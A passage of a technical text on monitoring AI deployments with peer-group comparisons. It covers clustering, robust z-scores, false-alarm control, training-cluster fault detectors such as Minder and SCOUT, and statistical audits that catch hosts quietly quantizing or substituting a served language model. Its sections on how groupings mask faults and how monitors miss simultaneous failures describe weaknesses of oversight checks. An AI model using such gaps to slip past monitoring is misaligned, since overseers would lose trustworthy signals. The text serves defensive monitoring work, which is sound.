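They used a version of k-means, one of the most common clustering algorithms. It works on summary features, such as a deployment's usual level and the size of its weekly swing, and the basic version has four steps:

1. Choose the number of clusters, k, and place k starting centres, for example at k of the deployments.
2. Assign every deployment to the nearest centre.
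3. Move each centre to the average position of its members.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no deployment changes cluster.

The version at Wells Fargo also moves the centres each time an account changes cluster, without waiting for the end of a round. Either way, the operator first has to standardise the features by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise a feature with large values, such as the number of daily conversations, will determine the clusters almost alone.

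As an example, the table gives six support agents' usual escalation rates, the difference between their usual Monday and Saturday rates, their tasks, and how far today's rate is from the usual rate for this day of the week. All figures are in percentage points.

| Agent | Usual rate | Monday minus Saturday | Task | Change today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | +6 | Refunds | +6 |
| B | 22 | +5 | Refunds | +6 |
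| C | 23 | −5 | Bookings | 0 |
| D | 11 | +7 | Bookings | 0 |
| E | 10 | −6 | Refunds | 0 |
| F | 12 | −4 | Bookings | 0 |

Suppose the operator asks for two clusters, using the usual rate and the weekly difference as features, and places the starting centres at C and F. After standardisation, A is at (1.2, 1.0), C at (1.0, −1.0) and F at (−0.8, −0.8). The squared distance from A to C is 3.9 and from A to F is 7.2, so A joins C. B also joins C, while D and E join F. The centres then move to (1.0, 0.3) and (−1.0, −0.3). No agent changes cluster in the next round, so the algorithm stops. It has divided the agents by level, with A, B and C in one cluster and D, E and F in the other.

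If the operator starts from B and C instead, the algorithm ends with A, B and D in one cluster and C, E and F in the other, now divided by the shape of their week. The standard remedy is to try many starting points and keep the result with the smallest total squared distance between members and their centres. Here the totals are 5.7 for the division by level and 5.5 for the division by shape, a difference too small to justify preferring one. Asking for four clusters cuts the total to 0.2 but leaves C and D each alone in a cluster, with no peers.

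The choice of grouping determines which agent the monitor flags. Suppose it flags any agent whose change today differs from the average change of its two peers by more than 5 points. Grouping by level puts C with A and B, which both rose by 6. C didn't change, so its residual is −6 and the monitor flags it. If the agents are grouped by shape, D takes C's place and the monitor flags D instead. If they are grouped by task, it flags E.

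Which flags are useful depends on why the readings for A and B changed. If a delivery strike has caused a wave of refund requests, the readings for all the refund agents should have risen, and E is the one to investigate. Perhaps its customers can no longer reach it. The flags on C and D would be false alarms. An operator who knows which events usually change the readings can therefore choose a better grouping than one who looks for general similarity.

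It's also possible that A and B share a broken tool, in which case all three groupings flag a healthy agent. A and B are never flagged themselves, because each always has the other as a peer, which keeps their residuals at +3. Comparing each with its own history would reveal the change at once, so when a monitor flags a deployment whose behaviour hasn't changed, the operator should check its peers first.

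### Matching patterns that arrive at different times

K-means on summary features ignores when things happened, unless the features include timing. Comparing two series day by day can be too sensitive to timing, because a one-day delay can make identical patterns look different. Suppose one agent's changes over five days are 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 and another's are 0, 0, 0, 5, 0. The absolute differences add up to 10, twice the distance between the first agent and one with no changes.

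Dynamic time warping removes such delays by stretching and compressing the two series until they match as well as possible, without changing the order of events. Let x(i) be day i of the first series and y(j) day j of the second. The algorithm fills in a grid, one cell for each pair of days, by the rule

D(i,j) = |x(i) − y(j)| + the smallest of D(i−1,j), D(i,j−1) and D(i−1,j−1)

The three options correspond to repeating a day of one series, repeating a day of the other, or advancing both. The first cell holds the difference between the two series' first days, and the last cell holds the warped distance. This distance is zero for the two agents, because the algorithm can match their single peaks and repeat quiet days to make up for the delay.

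Dynamic time warping helps when deployments go through the same events on different schedules, for instance because a vendor releases an update in stages. But a peer baseline compares readings at the same moment, so on day three the first agent is 5 points above a peer that dynamic time warping rates as identical. If one agent reliably follows another by a day, the operator can compare it with the other's reading from the day before. But dynamic time warping can match two series even when the delay between them varies. Limiting the warp to a day or two reduces this problem. Without a limit, the algorithm can also hide faults that consist of responding late.

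### How groupings fail

A group can be too small to judge its members, as with C and D in the four-cluster result. Slightly larger groups still give a poor estimate of normal variation. Suppose a monitor should wrongly flag a healthy deployment on only one reading in 1,000, and estimates the normal spread from today's peer readings alone. If the readings follow a normal distribution, the monitor should flag a deployment only when it is at least 3.4 of the peers' standard deviations from their mean with 100 peers, 5.3 with nine and about 36 with three. With three features, computing the Mahalanobis distance requires at least four peers.

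Clustering can easily produce small groups. In Robinson and Rudolphi's study, the software produced 20 clusters, and they kept seven and combined the other 13 into one called "Other". The combined group is larger, but its members may have nothing in common except that they fit nowhere else. It's better to compare deployments in small clusters with their nearest neighbours from any cluster, or to estimate the normal spread from many past days instead of one. If even the nearest neighbours are very different from a deployment, its own history is probably the better baseline.

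Peer groups also become outdated. The programme of the Royal Statistical Society's *Plastic Card Fraud Detection* (2007), a meeting at which Weston presented the method, says that a peer group is unlikely to track an account indefinitely. At Wells Fargo, a customer stayed in its original group no matter how much its dealings with the bank changed. AI deployments probably stop resembling their peers sooner. micro1 estimates that an evaluation stays useful for about five weeks. If deployments' behaviour changes at a similar pace, a group based on last year's data could be badly out of date.

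Regrouping agents often, using recent data, can hide faults. If several agents broke last week and the operator regroups them today, the algorithm may put the broken agents together because they now resemble one another. Each then looks normal beside the others. Weston and colleagues avoided this by using the first three months of data to choose peers and testing only the fourth month. An operator can likewise leave a gap between the data used for grouping and the readings under test. The gap should be longer than a fault usually takes to be noticed. A fault that is older than the gap, or has been present since installation, will still affect the grouping. To guard against such faults, the operator can group agents by attributes that faults can't change, such as task, customer type or language.

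The extreme case is choosing peers by the same reading that is being tested. Suppose forty healthy agents have escalation rates today spread evenly between 6% and 26%, and a faulty one is at 32%. The faulty agent is 16 points above the average of all forty, but only 7 points above the average of the five agents with the closest rates, because those five have the highest rates of the healthy agents.

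Choosing peers by earlier values of the same measurement is safer, but it can still mislead when deployments differ in size. Suppose a large agent's rate last month was 8 points above the overall average, and the operator chooses as its peers small agents that had the same rate. If half the variation among small agents' monthly rates is chance, these peers will on average be only 4 points above the overall average the following month. The large agent's rate contains little chance variation, so it will stay near 8 points above and look about 4 points too high although nothing is wrong. Choosing peers of similar volume, as Weston and colleagues did for other reasons, avoids most of this error.

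### Testing a group before relying on it

Clustering algorithms always return groups, even when the deployments have nothing in common, so the operator should check that the members of a candidate group move together. Q can serve as a first check. In whitened data with three features, each feature has a variance of 1, so the squared distance between two accounts picked at random averages 6. A peer group with a Q near 6 is generally no better than a group picked at random.

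That benchmark is too easy for typical deployments to meet. An account exactly at the population's average has an expected squared distance of only 3 from a random account, so it can have a low Q without having any real peers. For a fairer comparison, the operator could draw 99 random groups of the same size for the same deployment and compute Q for each. If the chosen group's Q isn't among the five lowest of the 100, the grouping is little better than chance.

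Q also penalises differences in level. Two agents with usual rates of 10% and 20% that rise and fall together have a poor Q but make excellent peers for a monitor that subtracts usual levels. For such a monitor, the operator should subtract the levels before computing Q.

The check is fair only on data that wasn't used to choose the group, because the peers will look close on the data used to select them. An operator with ten weeks of readings could choose peers from the first five weeks, then use the next five to compare the residuals from the peer baseline with those from the deployment's own history. If the peer baseline's residuals don't have the smaller variance, the group fails the practical test, whatever its Q. A good result can still mislead when the series have trends, because two series that both rise steadily look alike whether or not they react to the same events.

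The same test can help set the size of the group. In a small group, noise from individual neighbours affects the baseline, while a large group includes agents that don't resemble the target. The best size may differ between deployments. A conference abstract on the card-fraud work, by Weston, Hand and colleagues (*Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis*), mentions a method that selects the group size automatically for each account.

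### Changing clusters as a warning sign

Regular regrouping provides a second kind of evidence. Robinson and Rudolphi suggest that a customer's move from one cluster to another can itself help detect unusual behaviour. A support agent that moves from the refund cluster to the bookings cluster may look normal among its new peers, but somebody should find out why it moved.

Cluster numbers are no help in spotting such moves, because k-means may give the same cluster a different number each time it runs. The operator has to track companions instead. Tatusch, Klassen and Conrad, in *Loners stand out. Identification of anomalous subsequences based on group performance*, do this with a method called DACT. It clusters all the series afresh at each time point and measures how long each one stays with the same companions:

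stability = total time points shared with companions / (number of companions × number of time points)

A series' companions are all the series that have been in the same cluster as it at least once. If an agent's series spends five days with the same four companions, its stability is 1. If it has four new companions every day, it has 20 companions and shares one day with each, so its stability is 20/(20 × 5) = 0.2. DACT subtracts each series' stability from the highest stability in its current cluster and flags the series if the gap exceeds a threshold. The gap for a series that changes companions is therefore smaller when the other series in its cluster change companions too.

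In a test on 28 artificial series, the method found one random series and parts of three others that the researchers had designed to switch clusters. They then applied it to unemployment and education spending in 20 countries from 2010 to 2015. It flagged Korea, which was clustered with different countries at every step from 2011 to 2014. It also flagged Ireland and Jamaica, which had stayed in the same cluster from 2010 to 2014, because their small cluster had merged into a larger one.

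For example, suppose two agents form a cluster for three days and then join a cluster of eight others for two days. Each of the two has shared five days with its partner and two with each of the eight, which gives it a stability of 21/45, or 0.47. Each of the eight has a stability of 39/45, or 0.87. The gap of 0.40 exceeds the 0.3 threshold the researchers used for the countries, so DACT would flag both agents even though neither left anyone. An earlier method that counts only departures avoids this error but makes others. It flagged Kenya for the whole period because of one split, although Kenya had stayed with many of its companions.

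These tests are too small to show how often a change of cluster would indicate a real fault in an AI deployment. But the signal takes little computation, and the operator can make it more informative by scoring a deployment against its old peers for a few weeks after it moves. If its readings drift away from theirs while they remain in the same cluster, the deployment has changed. If the old peers have also moved to different clusters, the clusters were probably unstable.

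## Deciding when a deviation deserves an alarm

After choosing a peer group and computing a residual, the operator must decide how large a residual justifies an investigation. The most common rule, often called three sigma, flags any residual larger than three standard deviations. The simplest version of that rule can never raise an alarm in a group of ten deployments. If the operator checks a fleet of 10,000 deployments every hour, the rule raises about 27 alarms an hour even if all of them are healthy.

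### The ceiling on group z-scores

A z-score is the distance between a reading x and the mean m of its group, in units of the group's standard deviation s:

z = (x − m) / s

Calculating m and s once, from all n deployments, saves work, but it compares each deployment with a group that includes that deployment. A fault in one deployment then raises the group's mean a little and its standard deviation a lot, so beyond a certain point a larger fault barely raises the score.

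To find the limit, suppose that n − 1 deployments read 0 and one reads x. The mean is x/n, so the odd one out lies x(n − 1)/n above it. The usual formula, which divides by n − 1, gives a standard deviation of x/√n. The ratio of the two doesn't depend on x:

highest possible z = (n − 1)/√n

Any variation among the other deployments lowers the score further. The maximum score for ten deployments is 2.85, and a group needs at least eleven members to reach 3. Some software divides by n when it calculates s, which raises the maximum to √(n − 1). This is exactly 3 for ten deployments, so a rule that requires a score above 3 still never raises an alarm.

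Suppose that ten support agents' escalation rates changed today. Three fell by 1 point, three stayed the same, three rose by 1 point, and the tenth rose by 16 points. The tenth agent's z-score is 2.81. If it had instead stopped settling any conversations, and its rate had risen by 84 points to 100%, its z-score would be 2.84.

The simplest remedy is to leave out the deployment being tested and calculate m and s from the other nine. The rise of 16 points then scores 18.5. The threshold also has to be higher, as it did for the small peer groups discussed earlier, because if the noise is normal, a healthy deployment scores beyond ±3 against nine peers about 2.2% of the time, eight times the 0.27% that the normal distribution gives.

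Leaving out one deployment doesn't help much if two are broken. If the rate for one of the nine peers, which hadn't changed, also rises by 16 points, each faulty agent masks the other, and both score only 2.6.

The median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) handle this case. The MAD is the median of the readings' distances from the group's median. Multiplying it by 1.48 gives an estimate of the standard deviation if the noise is normal. In the example with two faulty agents, both score 10.5. The method tolerates faults in almost half the group, and the operator can leave the suspect in the group when calculating both statistics. However, with normal noise, the MAD needs about 2.7 times as many readings as the standard deviation to estimate the spread equally well.

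The MAD can also be zero. If more than half of the agents received no complaints today, an agent with one complaint is infinitely many MADs from the median. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026), a system that compares the processors training a language model, switches to the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the readings) when the MAD is zero, and to a scaled version of the full range if the interquartile range is also zero.

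### Ranks and their floor

Z-scores translate into false-alarm rates only if the operator knows the shape of the noise. Complaint counts and response times often have a long upper tail, which makes large scores more common than the normal distribution predicts. Ranks avoid this problem. The operator calculates how far each deployment is from the group's median, and counts how many of the n peers are at least as far away as the suspect:

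p = (1 + number of peers at least as extreme) / (n + 1)

This p-value is the probability that a healthy deployment would rank at least this high, provided that healthy deployments are interchangeable with their peers. It requires no assumption about the shape of the noise, because if all n + 1 deployments are healthy, each is equally likely to be the most extreme.

For the same reason, p can't be lower than 1/(n + 1). With twenty peers, the minimum is 1/21, or 4.8%. An operator who tested every agent daily and raised an alarm at that level would investigate each healthy agent about once every three weeks. Reducing false alarms to one per agent every 1,000 days would require 999 peers. Ranks also ignore the size of the deviation, so an agent slightly more extreme than every peer gets the same p-value as one that has stopped working.

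Ranking today's residual against past residuals as well can lower the floor. Twenty peers over fifty days provide 1,000 residuals, which lowers the floor to about 0.1%. But residuals from the same day are not fully independent, and fifty days is a long time for systems that change as fast as micro1's interviewer. Permutation tests, which can compare the outputs of two model endpoints, use the same kind of ranking but get their comparison values from reshuffled outputs instead of peers. They can generate thousands of these values.

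### Ten thousand checks an hour

Even a correct false-alarm rate becomes a problem when an operator runs many tests. If the noise is normally distributed, a healthy deployment is more than three standard deviations from its baseline 0.27% of the time. An operator who tests 10,000 healthy deployments every hour would therefore get an average of 27 false alarms an hour, or 648 a day. If the noise instead follows a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a standard model for data with frequent extremes, the same rule produces about 117 an hour.

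The Bonferroni correction, the crudest option, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a given hour to 5% across 10,000 tests, a test should raise an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.000005, which corresponds to 4.6 standard deviations. Many real faults don't reach that level. The fault of 4 units in the earlier example was 3.8 standard deviations from the peer baseline. A threshold of 3 standard deviations would catch it in 79% of hours, but a threshold of 4.6 would catch it in only 22%.

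The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which two statisticians published in 1995, is less strict because it limits the share of flags that are false instead of the chance of having any. The operator chooses an acceptable share q, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the largest k for which

kth smallest p-value ≤ kq/m

The monitor then flags the k deployments with the smallest p-values. Suppose there are ten deployments, q is 0.1, the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.022 and 0.025, and the rest are above 0.2. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. The third p-value is below the third threshold, so the monitor flags three deployments, including the second, even though its p-value is above the second threshold. Bonferroni's correction at the same level would flag only the first.

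If the tests are independent, at most 10% of the flags will be false on average. Residuals against a shared baseline are not quite independent, because an error in the baseline shifts all of them. In hours when nothing is wrong, every flag is false, and the procedure raises at least one flag in 10% of those hours, or about 2.4 times a day.

Ranks against twenty peers don't work with this procedure. For 10,000 deployments and q = 0.1, the strictest threshold is 0.00001, and a rank-based p-value that small would require 99,999 peers. With twenty peers, the smallest possible p-value is about 4.8%, and deployments with that p-value could pass a later threshold only if at least 4,762 of them had it in the same hour. In a single group of twenty-one deployments ranked against one another, the procedure can never flag anything, because without ties the kth smallest p-value is always k/21 and the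 threshold is k/210.

An operator who can investigate only a few cases may prefer to set the threshold so that it flags that many. Ohlsson and colleagues do this for aircraft with a method that adds a penalty for each aircraft whose behaviour it models separately from the fleet's. With no penalty every aircraft counts as abnormal, and with a large enough penalty none does, so an airline that can inspect three aircraft adjusts the penalty until the method flags three. This keeps the workload fixed, but it also flags three aircraft when the whole fleet is healthy. If the airline doesn't know how many abnormal aircraft to expect, Ohlsson and colleagues suggest setting the penalty with standard methods for choosing between statistical models, such as cross-validation.

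### Requiring the deviation to last

Chance deviations tend to be brief, while many faults continue until somebody fixes them. A persistence rule therefore raises an alarm only when the same deployment deviates several times in a row. If the noise is independent from hour to hour, requiring two consecutive hours beyond three sigma cuts false alarms across 10,000 deployments from 27 an hour to one every 14 hours. Requiring three cuts them to about one every seven months.

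The two-hour rule often works better than a higher threshold. It produces about as many false alarms as Bonferroni's correction but is more likely to catch a lasting fault of 3.8 standard deviations quickly. It raises an alarm within two hours 62% of the time, compared with 39% for the higher threshold.

The calculation depends heavily on deviations being independent from one hour to the next. A public holiday in one customer's country, for example, may disturb that customer's agent all day. If a chance deviation has a 50% probability of lasting into the next hour, the two-hour rule still produces 13.5 false alarms an hour. The operator should therefore measure how long harmless deviations last before choosing the number of repeats. Requiring consecutive deviations also misses intermittent faults, because one normal reading resets the count. A looser rule counts deviations within a period,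 such as two in five minutes.

### Minder: finding one faulty machine in a training job

Deng, Shi and colleagues (2024) measured how well several of these choices work together in Minder, a system ByteDance uses to find faulty machines in model-training jobs. The peers are machines working on the same job, and some jobs use more than 1,000 of them. The machines exchange results constantly, so one slow machine holds up all the others. In one case, a degraded connection inside a single machine slowed a 128-machine job for 40 minutes. Network throughput fell on every machine, but only the faulty one sent out a surge of pause requests.

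Machines in such a job are unusually easy to compare because the software divides the work evenly among them. Their processor use, memory use and network traffic rise and fall together from second to second. A fixed limit would be less useful, since normal values depend on the job. For example, 70°C is normal for a graphics processor (GPU) in a job that runs at a high clock speed but abnormal in one that runs at a low speed.

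Minder takes one metric at a time, such as processor use, and works as follows:

1. It divides each machine's per-second readings into short overlapping windows, for example of eight seconds. A small neural network, which has learned what windows of this metric usually look like, compresses and rebuilds each one. This removes brief jitter.
2. For each machine, it adds up the distances between that machine's rebuilt window and those of all the others.
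3. It standardises these sums, because they grow with the number of machines. The machine with the highest score becomes the candidate if its score exceeds a threshold.
4. It moves forward one second and repeats the comparison. If the same machine remains the candidate for four minutes, Minder raises an alarm.
5. If no machine meets that condition, it starts again with the next metric.

The metrics need to be analyzed separately because no single metric is abnormal in every kind of fault. Processor use was abnormal in 80% of memory errors but in no cases of degraded internal connections. Pause packets were abnormal in all of those cases but in only 8.6% of memory errors. Recall fell when Deng and colleagues trained one network on all the metrics.

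To decide which metrics to try first, they recorded the highest z-score among a job's machines for each metric, and trained a decision tree on these scores to tell faulty periods from normal ones. The mean and standard deviation include the suspect machine, so its z-score can't exceed 1.5 in a job with four machines or 31.6 in one with 1,000. A cut-off learned from large jobs might be impossible to reach in a small one.

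The researchers collected 150 faults over nine months, from jobs with between four and more than 1,500 machines. They trained the networks on the first three months of data and tested on the rest. For comparison, they replaced the denoising and distance steps with a method based on Mahalanobis distance, which summarised each machine's readings by statistics such as their mean and variance. They also tested several variants of Minder.

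| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Minder | 0.904 | 0.883 |
| Mahalanobis distance instead | 0.788 | 0.767 |
| No persistence rule | 0.757 | 0.777 |
| Fewer GPU metrics | 0.806 | 0.862 |
| More GPU metrics | 0.866 | 0.887 |
| Manhattan instead of Euclidean distance | 0.902 | 0.867 |

Removing the persistence rule reduced precision more than replacing the neural network did. An operator with limited time should probably start with persistence, which takes a few lines of code. Recall also fell, which is surprising because removing a persistence rule normally raises recall somewhat. It probably fell because, without the rule, a brief disturbance on a healthy machine can trigger the alarm before the real fault does, and Deng and colleagues count naming the wrong machine during a fault as a missed fault.

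That scoring choice also raises the reported precision. Only alarms in fault-free periods count as false, so fewer than 90% of all alarms may have named the right machine. The 150 cases include only faults that engineers could confirm by hand, which may be easier to detect than the others.

The four-minute limit was based on past faults, most of which disturbed a machine's readings for more than five minutes before the job stopped. A shorter limit produced more false alarms, and a longer one missed more faults. For AI agents, the same reasoning could lead to a very different limit. If the readings are daily and a fault harms customers from its first hour, waiting for three abnormal days before raising an alarm lets the harm continue throughout that time.

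Minder takes 3.6 seconds on average to fetch and process the data, which Deng and colleagues report as its reaction time. But a fault must last four minutes before Minder raises an alarm, and Minder typically checks each job every eight minutes, so an alarm would usually come between four and twelve minutes after the fault begins. That is still much faster than manual diagnosis, which took more than half an hour on average and sometimes days.

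### When 32 machines fail together

Minder works poorly when a network switch reboots. In ByteDance's set-up, a reboot takes 32 of 600 machines offline at once, and Minder can hardly distinguish them from the rest.

The way z-scores are calculated explains part of the difficulty. Suppose that all healthy machines look alike and all faulty ones look alike. If one machine among 600 is faulty, it is far from the 599 others, and its summed distance has a z-score of about 24. If 32 machines fail in the same way, each is far from only 568 others, and the 32 large sums inflate the standard deviation, so each faulty machine's z-score falls to 4.2. The persistence rule probably makes detection even harder, because it requires the same machine to keep the highest score, and 32 nearly identical machines could easily take turns having it.

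Deng and colleagues emphasise a different cause, which is how fast the fault spreads. The 32 machines exchange data with so many others that the whole job is disturbed almost immediately. This is spillover, where one deployment's fault affects its peers' measurements. Readings taken once a second are too coarse to show which machines changed first. In a separate experiment, the researchers degraded connections in two of four machines and recorded network traffic every millisecond. Minder identified both affected network cards from this data. The healthy cards sent their data at full speed and then waited, while the faulty ones sent theirs slowly and steadily.

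Simultaneous failures make up less than 1% of ByteDance's cases, and a separate monitoring system alerts engineers when a switch reboots. AI deployments that share a model or a host may fail together far more often.

### Improvements since Minder

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that checks shared equipment directly. Its monitor queries the network switches every 30 seconds and raises an alarm after two failed checks in a row. Detection takes about a minute and doesn't require healthy machines for comparison.

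The same system compares machines when a job hangs or slows down without an error message. It collects each machine's stack traces, which list the functions a program is running at that moment, and groups identical ones. It treats the largest groups as healthy. For a slowdown, it repeats this five times at ten-second intervals, each time marking the set of closely connected machines that contains the most outliers. It then removes the set with the most marks from the job. The five rounds take less than a minute, compared with four minutes for Minder. *Holmes* (2025) describes another training monitor and reports that it located irregularities within 30.3 seconds in a prototype and was 97.21% accurate in simulations.

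Wan and colleagues knowingly remove healthy machines along with faulty ones. They typically remove a set of eight, of which one or two are faulty. They accept this because a longer search would leave a job with around 10,000 GPUs idle. In one case the system removed six machines, and it took several days of stress testing to establish that two of them had defective processors.

The same trade-off applies to any alarm. Let P be the probability that a flagged deployment is faulty, c the cost of investigating a healthy one and h the harm from ignoring a faulty one. An alarm is worthwhile when Ph is greater than (1 − P)c, or

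P > c / (c + h)

If a needless investigation takes one hour of staff time and a missed fault does as much harm as losing 19 hours, the operator should investigate whenever P, the probability of a fault, is above 5%. P depends partly on how common faults are, so the operator can't calculate it by subtracting the p-value from one.

Amazon's system, Guard, flags a machine only when several measurements, such as temperature, power use and network errors, differ from those of its peers over consecutive periods. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system wrongly flagged 124 of 1,000 healthy samples and missed 78 of 1,000 faulty ones. In that test, where half the samples were faulty, 88% of the flags were correct, close to Minder's precision. If only one machine in 100 were faulty, the same error rates would make just 7% of the flags correct.

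Guard limits the damage by matching its response to the size of the slowdown. If the job hasn't slowed, a flagged machine keeps working under closer observation. If the job slows by about 10% and stays slow, Guard acts at the next checkpoint, when the job saves its progress. If the slowdown is 20% or more, Guard immediately restarts the job with a replacement machine. The suspect machine then goes through one or two hours of performance tests and returns to service if it passes. An operator of AI agents could similarly review a sample of conversations after a small deviation and suspend the agent only after a large one.

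Alibaba's *EROICA* (Guan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of comparisons by first comparing the job with its own recent past. It looks at individual workers (the processes that share the training) only if the job has become more than 5% slower or has stalled. For each function, it then compares a worker's behaviour with that of up to 100 randomly chosen workers and calculates the share that differ noticeably. It flags the worker if this share is more than five median absolute deviations above the median.

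A peer comparison can't detect a problem that affects every worker, so EROICA also uses fixed expected ranges. For instance, an ordinary Python function shouldn't hold up the job for more than 1% of the time. These ranges proved useful because the largest category of problems was inefficient customer code, which often runs on every worker. EROICA found the cause of 78 of 80 serious problems that existing tools had failed to explain. However, Guan and colleagues set the ranges from production experience, which few operators of AI agents have yet.

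SCOUT goes furthest in making the peers comparable. It periodically gives several processors the same inputs and random numbers and has them repeat the same small part of the training calculation. Healthy processors should produce identical results, so a single differing digit is evidence of a fault and no threshold is needed. SCOUT treats the result shared by more than half of the processors as correct. It needs at least three processors, because with two it can detect a disagreement but can't identify the faulty one. Timings vary even between healthy processors, so SCOUT uses the median and the MAD to compare them. In the tests of slow processors, a processor had to stand out in two consecutive rounds to be flagged.

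In Wang's tests, SCOUT located all 344 numerical errors in one series of deliberately introduced faults and raised no false alarms in 30 fault-free runs. With only 30 such runs, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10% per run, and the tests used at most 16 GPUs. The method also requires giving every peer identical work, which is possible with processors in a training job but not with support agents answering different customers.

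## Comparing hosts that serve the same language model

SCOUT compares processors by giving them identical work, and an auditor can do something similar with companies that run the same language model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so any company with enough hardware can run it. Several hosts usually sell access to a popular model, each through its own endpoint, a network address that accepts prompts and returns text. Sending every host the same prompts at the same time removes the differences in workload that complicate comparisons between support agents. But language models normally choose their words partly at random, so two faithful copies will answer the same prompt differently, and the auditor has to compare whole sets of answers.

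### Why one model behaves differently on different hosts

Some hosts change the model to save money. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16. The model then needs less memory and runs faster, but the rounding alters its behaviour slightly. In substitution, the host answers some or all requests with a cheaper model, such as a smaller one or an older version, but charges for the advertised one.

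Hosts can also change a model's behaviour without meaning to. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on five popular inference engines (programs that load a model's weights and generate text) and on a standard software library as a reference. They kept each model's weights, the hardware and the settings the same. One small reasoning model solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems on the reference library but 61.9% on the Ollama engine.

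They traced the gap largely to two Ollama defaults. Ollama added an extra start-of-text token to each prompt and applied a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse words it has already used. Removing the token raised the score by 7.4 points, and turning off the penalty raised it by 11.7. The choice of engine also changed the same model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts by 8.9 points, so safety test results from one host's endpoint may not hold for another's.

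Smaller differences come from arithmetic. Computers round when they add, and different software or hardware may add the same numbers in a different order, so the totals can differ in their last digits. If two candidate words are almost tied, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and with it the rest of the answer. Differences of this kind remained after Pape and colleagues aligned the prompts and settings, but no single optimisation consistently raised or lowered scores.

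Software versions can also affect a model's performance. In May 2026 the software company Red Hat tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on tasks that require several rounds of tool use, with different versions of the engine, vLLM, and of the layer that passes requests to it. The model scored 44.8% with both old versions and 51.4% with both new ones, but only 43.6% when Red Hat upgraded the layer alone. A host halfway through an upgrade could therefore differ noticeably from other hosts even though its copy of the model hasn't changed.

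### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

To compare two endpoints, an auditor sends both a fixed list of prompts, several times each, and measures how far apart their answers are. One common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel, a rule that scores how similar two answers are, and combines the scores like this:

MMD = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

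If both sets of answers come from the same model, an answer is as similar to those in the other set as to the others in its own, and the result is close to zero.

Suppose an auditor asks two hosts to name a colour, four times each. Host A answers red, red, red, blue. Host B answers blue, blue, blue, red. The kernel gives a pair of answers 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Three of the six pairs within each host's answers match, so the average similarity within each set is 0.5. Of the 16 pairs that combine an answer from A with one from B, six match, so the average similarity between the sets is 0.375. The MMD is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25.

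A permutation test checks whether chance could explain a distance this large. If the hosts run the same model, every way of dividing the eight answers into two sets of four is equally likely, so the auditor can calculate the distance for each one. Of the 70 possible divisions, 34 give a distance of at least 0.25. The p-value is 34/70, or 49%, so the test finds no evidence of a difference.

With twenty answers from each host in the same proportions, the p-value would be 0.4%. Forty answers can be divided into two groups of twenty in about 138 billion ways, so a program tries a few thousand random shuffles instead. With several prompts, it shuffles answers only within each prompt and combines the distances across prompts.

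The kernel in this example is useless for long answers, because even a faithful copy almost never produces the same paragraph twice. A less strict kernel counts the positions at which two answers match. For example, "Order ships Monday" and "Order ships Tuesday" match at two of three positions. This kernel is fast but sensitive to alignment. "Your order ships Monday" and "Order ships Monday" match at no position, because the extra word shifts the rest by one.

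Energy distance has the same structure but starts from differences instead of similarities:

energy distance = 2 × average difference between A and B − average difference within A − average difference within B

In the colour example, this also gives 0.25 if the distance between two answers is 0 when they match and 1 when they don't. For longer text, a program usually converts each answer into an embedding and measures the distance between the embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts have similar numbers.

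### Model Equality Testing: hosts against a reference copy

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, use MMD with the position-counting kernel to compare an endpoint with a reference copy, a trusted installation of the published weights. They first tried the test on quantized and watermarked versions of five models, which they made themselves. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. With 25 prompts and an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Power is the recall for a known change, here the share of trials in which the test flagged the altered model.

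The median hides large differences between types of change. The test is also weaker when it compares characters instead of tokens, which an auditor often has to do because many endpoints return only text. The table shows the test's power when comparing characters for one model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Change | Power |
|---|---|
| 4-bit quantization | 100% |
| Replacement by the larger Llama 3.1 70B | 75% |
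| Watermark | 32% |
| 8-bit quantization | 7% |

The test flags 5% of unaltered models by chance, so a power of 7% is barely better than guessing. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reached a compatible conclusion about a different test: whether an auditor could detect 4-bit quantization depended on the model and the prompts.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints at nine hosts in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. They used two reference copies, one at full precision and one at 16 bits, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. The test flagged 11 of the 31, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four. Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together. Eight of the 11 failed on prompts based on Wikipedia, and the other three failed only on coding or chat prompts, so an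 auditor should use prompts similar to the users' own.

All these endpoints served Llama 3 or 3.1, which newer models have long since replaced, so the results are weak evidence about the same hosts today. A flagged endpoint doesn't necessarily give worse answers. The measured distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their coding scores. *DiFR* (2025), which also found large differences between public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, treats a high score on its test as evidence of a different configuration and draws no conclusion about quality.

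Model Equality Testing compares each host with the reference, but Gao and colleagues also measured distances between hosts. Although Amazon's Llama 3 70B endpoint passed the reference test, it was among the furthest from the other hosts. The test may have missed a real difference, because requiring an endpoint to fail against both copies of the reference reduces the test's power.

### Stability Monitor: hosts against their past and their peers

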